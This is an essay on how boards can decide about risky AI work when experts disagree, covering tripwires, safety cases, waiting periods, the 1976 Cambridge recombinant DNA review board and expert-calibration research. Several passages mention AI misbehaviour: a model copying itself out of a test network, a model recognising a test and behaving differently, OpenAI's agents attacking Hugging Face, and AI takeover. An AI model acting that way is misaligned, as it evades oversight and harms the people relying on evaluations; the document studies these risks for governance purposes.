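A board can put off deciding which camp is right. It can ask both camps to agree on what to observe next and what the board will do after each possible result, then let the work go only as far as that observation. Biologists worked under rules of this kind in the 1970s, when riskier recombinant DNA experiments required stronger containment. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want a similar approach for AI, in which companies would agree on limits to how capable their systems become and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

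Because tests can settle only facts, the approach helps much less when experts disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when to develop wild land that nobody could later restore. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. All three found that the reversible choice has an extra value, known as *option value*, if the people deciding will learn something useful later.

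Suppose a dam is worth 12 units. The valley it would flood is worth either 0 or 20, with equal chances, depending on whether a plant that grows only there yields a medicine. The valley is worth 10 on average, so building is better if the planners must decide now. But suppose botanists will have the answer in a year, and a dam built a year late is worth 11. If the planners wait, they end up with either a valley worth 20 or a dam worth 11, an average of 15.5. The whole gain comes from the botanists' answer, since without it waiting would only reduce the dam's value by 1.

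An expert who recommends delay "to keep our options open" should therefore be able to say what the board will learn from the delay. The delay also has to be reversible, and people disagree about whether a pause in AI would be. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous forum writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, so restarting after a pause would be difficult. Katja Grace thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long, since people would hardly forget about something so valuable. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) worries instead that developers would resume later in a worse position.

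All three discuss a halt to the whole field. A single company can restart a training run much more easily, as OpenAI did after a two-week pause in 2026.

### How much a test is worth

The *value of information* is how much better a decision can be expected to turn out if the board learns something first. In the numerical example, a board that gives the two camps equal weight and learns nothing more will delay, for an expected loss of 2.2625 units. Now suppose a study could tell it for certain which camp is right. The board would proceed if the answer was camp A and lose 0.05, or delay if it was camp B and lose 3.5. Before the study reports, each answer is equally likely, so the expected loss is

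(0.05 + 3.5) / 2 = 1.775.

Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 2.2625 − 1.775, or about 0.49 units.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test names the wrong camp 20% of the time, whichever camp is right. After a result favouring camp A, the board is 80% confident in camp A. Proceeding then has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.04, and delaying 0.8 × 1.025 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 1.52, so it proceeds. After a result favouring camp B, the losses are 4.01 from proceeding and about 3.01 from delaying, so it delays. The two results are equally likely, and the average loss is

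(1.04 + 3.005) / 2 ≈ 2.02.

The test is worth 0.24 units (2.26 − 2.02), about half as much as perfect knowledge. If it were wrong more than about 39% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the board would delay regardless of the result.

A study should not hold up the decision if its expense and the time it takes add up to a loss of more than 0.24 units. A year's delay loses 1 unit, so three months loses about 0.25, and the board should not wait that long for this test even if the researchers work for free. But if the three months count towards the year's delay that the board would order after a bad result, the time is wasted only when the result favours camp A. That happens half the time, so the expected loss from waiting falls to about 0.125 and the test is worth having.

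Some tests that interest both camps can't change the board's decision. In 2023, sceptics put the chance that evaluators would find AI models able to copy themselves at 1%, and concerned experts put it at 25%. Suppose camps A and B gave those same answers. If the evaluators found such models, the board's confidence in camp B would rise from 50% to 96%. If they didn't, it would fall only to 43%, because camp B had also thought a negative result likely. The board prefers delay when its confidence in camp B is above 39%, so it would delay either way.

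Tests are also worth less to a board that has nearly made up its mind. If the board were 95% confident in camp B, even perfect knowledge would be worth only about 0.05 units.

### When the board can learn only by proceeding

Waiting doesn't help if the evidence comes only from doing the work. For example, nobody can observe how a new AI model behaves until someone trains it. David Collingridge described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. He advised preferring choices whose mistakes are easy to find and correct.

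A small first stage can sometimes do this. Suppose the board can run one that carries a tenth of the project's risk and shows which camp is right. If camp A is right, the board finishes the project, with an expected loss of 0.05 as before. If camp B is right, the board delays the rest. The expected loss is then 0.5 from the first stage, 1 from the delay and 2.25 from the remaining risk, for a total of 3.75. The average of 0.05 and 3.75 is 1.90, compared with 2.26 for delaying at once. The first stage is worthwhile as long as it carries less than about two-fifths of the total risk.

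OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company taking roughly this approach. It held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, while it ran smaller training runs to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked.

The calculation holds only if a small trial is less dangerous than a large one and still reveals the danger. Either condition can fail. A virus that escapes from a modest experiment might spread as far as one from a big programme, and a small AI model might lack the ability that makes a larger one dangerous. A board should ask camp B what it expects the small trial to show. If camp B expects the small trial to go well and the full project to end in disaster, the board will learn almost nothing from a good trial result.

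### How to write a tripwire

A *tripwire* is an observable result, fixed in advance, that triggers a stated action such as a halt. It needs six parts. The example in the table is invented.

| Part | What the board writes down | Example for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What someone will observe | Whether the model can copy itself out of a sealed test network |
| Threshold | Which result counts | One success in 300 attempts |
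| Measurer | Who runs the test and reports the result | An outside evaluator chosen before training starts |
| Action | What happens, how soon, and who does it | The head of research stops training within a day, without another vote |
| Expiry date | When the condition lapses unless the board renews it | In twelve months |
| Restart rule | What has to happen before work resumes | The company adds safeguards, and the model fails all 300 attempts in a new test |

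The hardest part of fixing conditions in advance is choosing what to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and lower is better. On private code that OpenAI keeps out of training, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76 (reported by The Rupture Brief in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

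Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected that each company measures perplexity on its own code, so nobody can compare the scores. He also warned that a cap on pretraining would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, which might be more dangerous. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same perplexity score, about 0.904, but Anthropic's internal capability index puts them at 127 and 142.5, so a perplexity tripwire would not have distinguished them. Lifland and colleagues would use a combined index of many tests and keep some of the tests private, which makes it harder for companies to train models to pass them.

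OpenAI already uses a condition set in advance to decide when to pause its own training runs. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They don't have to prove that the danger is real first, since it could grow while they investigate.

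Boards tend to overlook the last two parts. An expiry date reassures camp A that a temporary condition won't become permanent through neglect. A restart rule has to limit retests, as the example in the table shows, because an unsafe model can pass by chance. A model that escapes once per 100 attempts, on average, still has about a 5% chance of failing to escape 300 times in a row. If the company can repeat the whole test ten times, the model has about a 40% chance of passing at least once, even if the new safeguards do nothing.

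### Why opposed camps can accept the same tripwire

Camp A expects a tripwire to do little harm because it will seldom go off, while Camp B expects it to go off and prevent a disaster. In the numerical example, suppose the board runs the test that is wrong 20% of the time, at no cost, and proceeds or delays according to the result.

| Policy | Loss that camp A expects | Loss that camp B expects |
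|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0.05 | 5 |
| Test, then follow the result | 0.245 | 3.8 |
| Delay | 1.025 | 3.5 |

The test is each camp's second choice, but much closer to its first choice than to its last. Camp A does better by accepting the test than by fighting for permission to proceed if it thinks it has more than a 20% chance of losing the argument, and the same threshold happens to apply to camp B. So both camps can do better by agreeing to the test, even if each is fairly confident of winning over the board.

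They do have to agree on how reliable the test is. That could be difficult with AI, since a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. If camp B thinks dangerous models usually pass, it will see the test as little more than permission to proceed.

### Safety cases as the condition

A tripwire only catches dangers that somebody thought to measure. To cover more dangers, a board can require a *safety case* before each step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power, and *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* argues that they could also help AI companies and their regulators.

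In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation would be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

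*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report by 卜, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. The company must document how it trains the model to behave well, contains it, and monitors it. A colleague who did not help write the documents then looks for holes in their argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety, and the chief scientist review the result, and any one of the three can veto the run. The company also needs a plan for pausing every affected run at once if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument. OpenAI said it was still putting the guidelines into practice.

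Because each of the three reviewers has a veto, stopping is the default. If each reviewer independently misjudged 10% of runs, together they would block 27% of the safe runs and approve one in a thousand dangerous runs. Reviewers who all read the same documents will approve more of the dangerous runs, though the dissent report offers some protection if its author has access to evidence the training team didn't select.

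The AI Futures Project opposes using safety cases to set the pace for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a rule under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it can't. Westover objects that deployment isn't the only danger, because thieves could steal a company's methods and build the dangerous model themselves. Stopping only when a model looks dangerous is also like braking only at the edge of a cliff, since the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

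The second objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let the work continue. Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, so companies would take the same risks with official approval.

OpenAI's guidelines partly meet the first objection because they apply during training as well as at deployment. The second objection is harder to answer. If no convincing argument for safety is possible yet, honest auditors will reject every safety case, and the condition becomes a pause with no end date. Westover accepts that safety cases might also hold AI back for too long. Before adopting safety cases, a board should decide what happens if auditors can't tell whether a system is safe, and name the research that would allow a later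 case to succeed.

The disagreement is partly about timing, even within the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues' best guess at the ideal system is a limit on risk enforced by outside assessors, though they also called it the hardest to run well. As a stopgap, Westover prefers cruder rules, such as barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, or cutting the computing power they use for that research to 10% of its level at the end of 2026. An auditor can check a date or an amount of computing power far more easily than an argument about safety. But such rules slow safe and dangerous work alike, and no test result ends them.

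### Waiting periods

Amodei's proposed law includes a rule of this cruder kind. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement without banning the routine uses of AI in research that companies have relied on for years.

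Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. The commitment, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), applies for 14 days after the company trains each model that advances the frontier. Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems.

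Two groups have estimated how much delay the waiting periods would cause. Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's median figures for automation. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
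|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume, generously, that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same forecasting model, so they would share any mistake in it. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large.

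Even the longer wait falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping research on AI capabilities at 15% of companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They doubt that even this would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put a more lasting policy in place.

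Häggström criticizes the 14-day wait much more harshly. If humans are six model generations away from losing control, the waits would delay that loss by only 84 days, even if no progress happens during them. Häggström thinks Anthropic should consider abandoning the project instead.

A short wait can still be worthwhile if evaluators use it to test the new model before it helps to build the next one. On the example's invented figures, a 14-day wait loses about 0.04 units, so it would be worthwhile even if the test were wrong 36% of the time. A 90-day wait would be worthwhile only if the test were wrong less than about 19% of the time. Amodei's law would also require a risk assessment whenever a company starts using a new frontier model internally, and that assessment could serve as the test. But Anthropic's 14-day commitment, as worded, specifies only a length of time. A board could turn it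 into a tripwire by naming the test results that would extend the wait.

Amodei said Anthropic would extend the pretraining delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Outsiders can't check whether a company is satisfied, so the condition would be better if it specified the security tests Anthropic has to pass.

### Do thresholds move when someone reaches them?

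Whoever sets a threshold may be able to raise it when a project reaches it. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework gives some grounds for this worry. The framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tracks and what safeguards they require. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the removal of persuasion from the list of tracked dangers, and that one accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". AINews quotes a new clause that lets OpenAI adjust, and so possibly loosen, its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

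In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Without waiting for certainty, it required monitoring from 7 August whenever Astra used tools, and it applied its strictest security rules to work involving the model. It had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and many other workloads stayed on hold until they met the new standards. OpenAI estimated that monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

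At the same time, OpenAI said it would revise the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) took this as an admission that the framework was out of date. So a company can make a real sacrifice when it reaches a threshold and rewrite the rules in the same month. The episode is weak evidence that the threshold caused the pause, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face weeks earlier and the company cited both events. In its announcement, OpenAI also gave no measurable condition for resuming the largest run, saying only that it wanted more evidence of alignment.

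A board needs to be able to change its thresholds, because some will turn out to be badly chosen. But it can decide in advance who may change them and when a change takes effect. For instance, raising a threshold could require a two-thirds vote, and the new threshold could apply only to projects that start after the vote, so that nobody could use the change to rescue a project that had already failed. The expiry date also helps, because it gives the board a regular time to correct mistakes when no result is pending.

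The same rule should apply to camp B. If a model passes the agreed test, people who still think it is dangerous will be tempted to demand a harder one before the work continues. They may be right about the danger, but if they demand a harder test, camp A would have little reason to agree to another tripwire.

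## Give the question to a panel of citizens

Tests can show how dangerous a technology is, but someone still has to decide how much danger is acceptable. Philosopher of science Sheldon Krimsky, Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the role of science in politics, and others hold that the people who would bear the risk should make this choice. According to a Physics Today notice for a book by William Lowrance, scientists estimate risks, and the public or its representatives then decide whether something is safe.

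In the numerical example, citizens would choose the loss from a catastrophe, *L*, in place of the invented 50 units. Delay is better when the pooled probability of catastrophe is above 2/*L*. Under the ordinary average (5.05%), the board should delay if *L* is more than about 40, and under the geometric mean (1.04%) if it is more than about 190. If the panel chose a value outside that range, both averages would lead to the same decision. Few panels would name a number, though. The best-known one, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, instead said which safeguards would make the risk acceptable.

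### The Cambridge hearings

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at P3, the second-highest of four levels of physical containment in the new federal guidelines. A P3 laboratory restricts who can enter and keeps the air pressure low so that air flows in, not out. Harvard's biologists disagreed about the plan. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that one professor said he would move his office if the university built the laboratory. Worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to a meeting about the plan, and on 8 June a local weekly ran the cover story "Biohazards at Harvard". Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a hearing.

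The hearing took place on 23 June in a packed City Hall, where one protester's sign read "No recombination without representation!", according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*. MIT's film of the hearing, *Hypothetical Risk*, shows Vellucci telling the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning acronyms. Mark Ptashne of Harvard and Maxine Singer of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) defended the research, while Ruth Hubbard of Harvard and Jonathan King of MIT warned against it. Councillors asked whether the risk was zero, and the scientists answered with probabilities, which did not reassure the audience.

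After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work at P3 and P4 (the highest level). In Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), a group of left-wing scientists complained that supposedly safer experiments could continue with almost no physical barriers. They also said Harvard's representatives had arranged the speakers on both sides.

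Histories differ on how long the moratorium lasted because the council extended it in stages. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports a three-month extension, which explains why other writers give a total of six months. In January 1977 Vellucci asked for 90 more days and the council agreed to 30, making seven months in all. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here To Stay* reports that MIT's P3 laboratories were ready only in late December and that Harvard's would not be finished until June. The ban therefore kept finished laboratories waiting for only about six weeks.

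### Who sat on the review board

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Sullivan considered a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but thought the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of biologists. He explained in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) that the scientists were the ones in dispute, and that he would struggle to find any who had not already taken a side. He appointed nine residents, whom Cramer listed at the time in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*.

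| Member | Description in August 1976 |
|---|---|
| Francis Comunale (chair) | City health commissioner |
| Daniel Hayes (vice-chair) | Businessman and former mayor |
| John Brusch | Doctor specialising in infectious diseases |
| Constance Hughes | Public health nurse and social worker |
| Sister Mary Lucille Banach | Secretary to a hospital's board of directors |
| Sheldon Krimsky | Associate director of a policy programme at Tufts University |
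| William LeMessurier | Structural engineer |
| Mary Nicoloro | Member of a neighbourhood committee and director of a family services organisation |
| Cornelia Wheeler | Former city councillor |

Some later accounts say the panel had eight members. Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, explain that the chair gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, which left four men and four women voting. Cambridge Day (2026) says there were seven members, which doesn't match the list. Accounts of the members' occupations also differ, partly because the city described some members by their civic roles instead of their jobs. Cambridge Day mentions a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, while Park and Thacher mention a saleswoman and a homemaker.

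The members were laypeople in that none of them did biological research, but several worked in health, two had held elected office, and Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People. Sullivan had looked for people with no stake in the research and did not try to draw a random sample.

### How the board reached its answer

Sullivan asked whether recombinant DNA work at P3 containment "may have any adverse effect on public health within the City". The board could request laboratory plans and reports from the universities' safety committees and, with his approval, hire consultants. Members started with the federal guidelines and a large file of material from both sides. They were given two months but took more than four, usually meeting twice a week. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours.

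*A Controversy On Tape* describes the board members working much like a jury, cross-examining experts for and against the research. Witnesses included NIH officials, eminent supporters of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. Scheffler writes that the board wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the work was safe for the city. It can't have applied that standard literally, because according to The Economist's *One city's concern*, the members concluded that nobody properly knew either the risks or the benefits, and they still let the work go ahead.

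Krimsky's own comments, printed with Park and Thacher's article, help to explain this. Scientists who called the research risk-free had relied on analogies, evolutionary theory and a small amount of data, and some members doubted that tests under ideal conditions would hold in a working laboratory. So the board asked for protection in case the scientists were wrong. In a unanimous report of 21 December 1976, it approved P3 work under the federal guidelines, with additions:

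- every P3 experiment had to use a weakened strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, certified at a level called EK2, that rarely survives outside a laboratory;
- laboratories had to write a safety manual, train all their staff, and test whether their new organisms resisted common antibiotics;
- they had to try to detect escaped organisms in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses to the city;
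- each institution's safety committee had to include a technician and a resident with no ties to the institution.

Hayes, who had taken over as chairman, said the EK2 rule added caution "at not much trouble to the researcher". The board thought some experiments that then required P4 might later be allowed at P3, and it wanted a second barrier if that happened.

Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that two Harvard scientists on opposite sides praised the board. George Wald, who opposed the research, said that the board had "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported it, was also impressed. His one reservation was that he thought the EK2 rule made P3 laboratories safe enough for P4 experiments.

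On 7 February 1977 Vellucci proposed a complete ban and lost, then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's recommendations. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned any experiment that needed more containment than P3 with EK2. It set fines of $200 a day, let the health commissioner close a laboratory that broke the rules, and created a city committee to inspect the work. It also applied to private companies, which the federal guidelines did not bind.

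Some scientists resented the result. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city had forbidden experiments that NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." The city's new health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, acknowledged that he knew of no other place with such prohibitions. He thought researchers who lacked safe enough organisms had a reason to create some.

### Why it worked in Cambridge

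The city had several advantages that other boards would find hard to reproduce.

| Condition | Cambridge | Company board | National body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Riskier work stopped while the panel studied | Can stop its own work, but rivals continue | Can stop domestic work if the law allows, but foreign rivals continue |
| A bounded question | One class of experiment in one city | Possible for a single training run or release | Harder for a whole technology |
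| Public information | Published guidelines, and laboratory plans on request | Much of the evidence is a trade secret | Can demand evidence if the law allows, but may have to keep it secret |
| Authority over the site | Public health powers over every laboratory in the city | Its own laboratories only | Every laboratory in the country, if the law allows |

A citizen panel on AI might struggle most to find enough time. If Amodei is right that a dangerous swarm of agents could be 6 to 12 months away, a four-month inquiry would take a third to two-thirds of that time. A company could start its inquiry before it needs the answer, and ask about a kind of capability instead of a finished model.

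Park and Thacher also attribute the board's independence to the scientists and technicians in Cambridge who openly disputed what Harvard, MIT and NIH said, which gave members well-informed critics to question. The people who best understand an AI company's unreleased models usually work for the company, so a citizens' panel would need a way to hear from employees who disagree with their managers without exposing those employees to retaliation.

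The city's authority also stopped at its borders, so residents could be fairly sure that no P4 experiment was happening next door, but not that nobody was doing one elsewhere. Ackermann warned in February that if scientists couldn't do the research in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town (quoted in Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who feared that the city's rules would delay his work, cloned genes at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory.

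The argument for citizen panels is that the people who bear the risk should make the decision, which is awkward when the risk extends far beyond the panel's community. When a reporter asked Daniel Branton, head of Harvard's biohazards committee, about the danger to residents, Branton asked why anyone would talk only about Cambridge. He said people came to Harvard from everywhere, and an escaped organism could reach the whole world. By that reasoning, nine residents of one city could not consent for everyone at risk, and a panel from one country could not decide for everyone an AI system might harm. Panel members could still refuse the risk on their own behalf, and others would remain free to do the same.

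### Would laypeople simply follow the better speakers?

According to the National Library of Medicine, when the federal government added non-scientists to its own committee on recombinant DNA, Paul Berg and other scientists protested that laypeople would not understand the issues. A related worry is that people who can't check a technical claim will believe whoever presents it best. Cambridge Day gives this some support, since advocates of the research had the more polished case in 1976 and the panel let the research proceed.

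The existing data also supported them, so we can't tell from the outcome whether polish or evidence persuaded the panel. The added safeguards suggest that members were not simply deferring, because Harvard and NIH scientists had assured them that the federal guidelines were more than adequate. Park and Thacher point out that government leaders can't check most technical claims either. They decide which experts to believe, partly by looking at what those experts stand to gain, and ordinary citizens can do that too. This is a fair reply, but it helps less when honest experts disagree and neither side has much to gain.

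Another complaint is about who should control research. *Who Decides Who Decides?* describes academics' basic belief that people outside a field must not arbitrarily restrict its research, and warns that citizen involvement would set a precedent. The review board answered that the value of knowledge can't justify putting the public at risk "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". The board's rules restricted how scientists did certain experiments, and most of the rules would have been familiar to factory managers.

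### The question was narrow

Sullivan's question left out a great deal. Park and Thacher wanted the board to ask who would gain from genetic engineering, what it might do to ecosystems, and which other approaches to disease people were neglecting. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the research, later said the debate had almost completely ignored bioterrorism. The board wrote that the broader ethical issues were beyond its charge and needed the widest possible public discussion.

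A narrower question is easier to answer, and the board might never have agreed on an answer to one about the future of genetics. But the official who wrote the question also shaped the answer. Sullivan asked the citizens whether the work might harm public health, which is a question of fact, although their claim to decide rests on values. They turned it into a question about which conditions would make the work acceptable. A board convening a panel today would do better to ask that question directly and let the panel's members add to it after hearing the first witnesses.

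### What one success can prove

Nobody has linked a public health crisis to recombinant DNA work in Cambridge or anywhere else, including places without a citizens' panel, so Cambridge's good record is weak evidence of whether the panel's extra safeguards were needed. *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005) lists other criteria, such as whether participation made a decision more acceptable, brought in more information, or made the process more democratic. Cambridge does well on acceptance, given the praise from Wald and Meselson and the 9–0 vote, but a board can't use any of these criteria to tell whether the decision was right.

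The benefits to business are easier to trace. GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) reports that scientists credit the hearings with making Cambridge a global centre for biotechnology. Scheffler found support for part of this in the internal papers of Biogen, an early biotechnology company. Biogen preferred Cambridge when choosing a site in 1980, partly because "the battle […] has been fought" there, while the rules in neighbouring towns were still uncertain. Its advisers also insisted on a site near Harvard and MIT, so the city would probably have attracted such companies anyway.

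Somerville, next door, had no rules and had held no inquiry when another company, the Genetics Institute, proposed a laboratory there in late 1980. The company dismissed earlier fears as the work of radicals and self-interested politicians, and Ptashne, its founder, offered to swallow anything it made. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan and were not persuaded. The city would not issue a permit, so the company gave up on the site and later settled in Cambridge. The comparison suggests that a citizen panel can help, though the company's tactlessness may have mattered as much as the lack of a panel.

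Cambridge also failed to maintain its rules adequately. The council accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978, and by spring 1979 the inspection committee had too few members to enforce anything. The council passed a new version in 1981, largely because Biogen wanted a stable agreement before it started building. Vellucci voted against the new version.

### Later citizens' panels

Organisers elsewhere have since used lay panels to consider many technologies. In a *consensus conference*, which the Danish Board of Technology made popular, a small group of laypeople studies a subject, questions experts in public and writes a joint report. Health Canada counts about 30 such panels in a dozen countries between 1987 and mid-1999, 18 of them run by the Danish board. These panels show that the format can be repeated, which the Cambridge case alone could not show.

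Most of these panels had much less power than the one in Cambridge. Sixteen people took part in Britain's first consensus conference in 1994, on plant biotechnology, and the organisers hoped the panel's report would influence policymakers, according to Times Higher Education's *Lay panel to witnesses academic witnesses* (1994). The Cambridge council had stopped the work while it waited for its panel's advice, and it turned that advice into law within seven weeks. Cambridge held a town hall meeting about AI in 2025, but people at a town hall don't spend months on the evidence or have to agree on a recommendation.

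Low stakes can also weaken a panel's inquiry. An organiser of a US citizens' panel wrote for the IIED, a development research institute, that the panel had no government sponsor and no money to pay expert witnesses. Most of the experts would not commit to two days, so the organisers dropped the session in which the laypeople would have cross-examined all of them together. The organiser estimated that a national panel would cost $300,000 to $500,000, which is small compared with the sums at stake in a major technology. Experts in Cambridge had a stronger reason to attend, because the riskier experiments could not begin until the city decided. An AI company could give its own panel the same leverage by promising not to start a particular training run until the panel has reported.

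## Whether experts' probabilities of unprecedented disasters can be trusted

A citizens' panel, like any other board, would soon ask its witnesses how likely a catastrophe is. The approaches described so far differ widely in how much they rely on the answer. Pooling experts' probabilities is worthwhile only if those probabilities contain information about the danger. People who favour precaution, or conditions fixed in advance, usually suspect that they contain little. Researchers have collected a good deal of evidence on this, though almost none of it comes from actual catastrophes.

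### The record of Cooke's method

The largest collection of scored expert judgements comes from Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by how well they answer calibration questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews 33 studies commissioned between 2006 and March 2015 by bodies such as the European Commission and the US Department of Homeland Security. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. The studies' subjects included flight-crew errors and invasive carp in Lake Erie.

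Fewer than a third of these experts were statistically accurate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) covered more studies in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* and found that only about a quarter of experts (133 of 516) passed, even with a lenient pass mark, a calibration score of 0.05. Most panels did have one or two members who passed, so the harder task is identifying them.

Weighting experts by performance seems to help. When Colson and Cooke tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, the weighted forecast beat an equal-weight forecast in 32 of the 33 studies. That test favors performance weighting, because the analysts had chosen the weights to do well on those questions. *Cross-validation* is fairer. With ten calibration questions, for example, the analyst sets the weights using eight, tests the combined forecast on the other two, and repeats this for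 all 45 possible pairs. Performance weighting then won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, a result like that would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the cross-validation to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weighting won in 42.

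The performance-weighted forecast scored higher than the equal-weight forecast because it gave narrower ranges. The score multiplies calibration by information, and on calibration alone the equal-weight forecast did slightly better, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. (A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5.) But the performance-weighted forecast was about twice as informative, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide. Narrower ranges are useful to someone estimating next year's food prices, but a board worried about catastrophe cares most about the far end of the range and might reasonably prefer the wider one.

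Earlier reviews were less favourable. Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weighting did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 40 studies and found no significant difference. Cooke replies that leaving out one question biases the test against his method. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined forecast gives that tail only a 32% chance. The objection is fair, though Cooke also co-wrote the two favourable reviews.

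Another test supports the view that some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, a thousand times per study. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas it should have done so in only two or three if luck alone separated the experts.

### From known quantities to rare disasters

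None of these tests used the questions that the clients wanted answered. Colson and Cooke point out that researchers rarely get to observe the answers to those questions, which is why people ask experts. The studies therefore show that skill on some calibration questions carries over to others. Critics doubt that it also carries over to rare catastrophes, and no one has the data to show that it does.

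Calibration questions, whose answers the tester already knows, are a better test of experts' judgment in some subjects than in others. In one food-safety study, experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. Someone who does well on questions like that probably has sound views on other foodborne infections. It is much harder to write calibration questions similar to the question of whether an AI system will escape human control.

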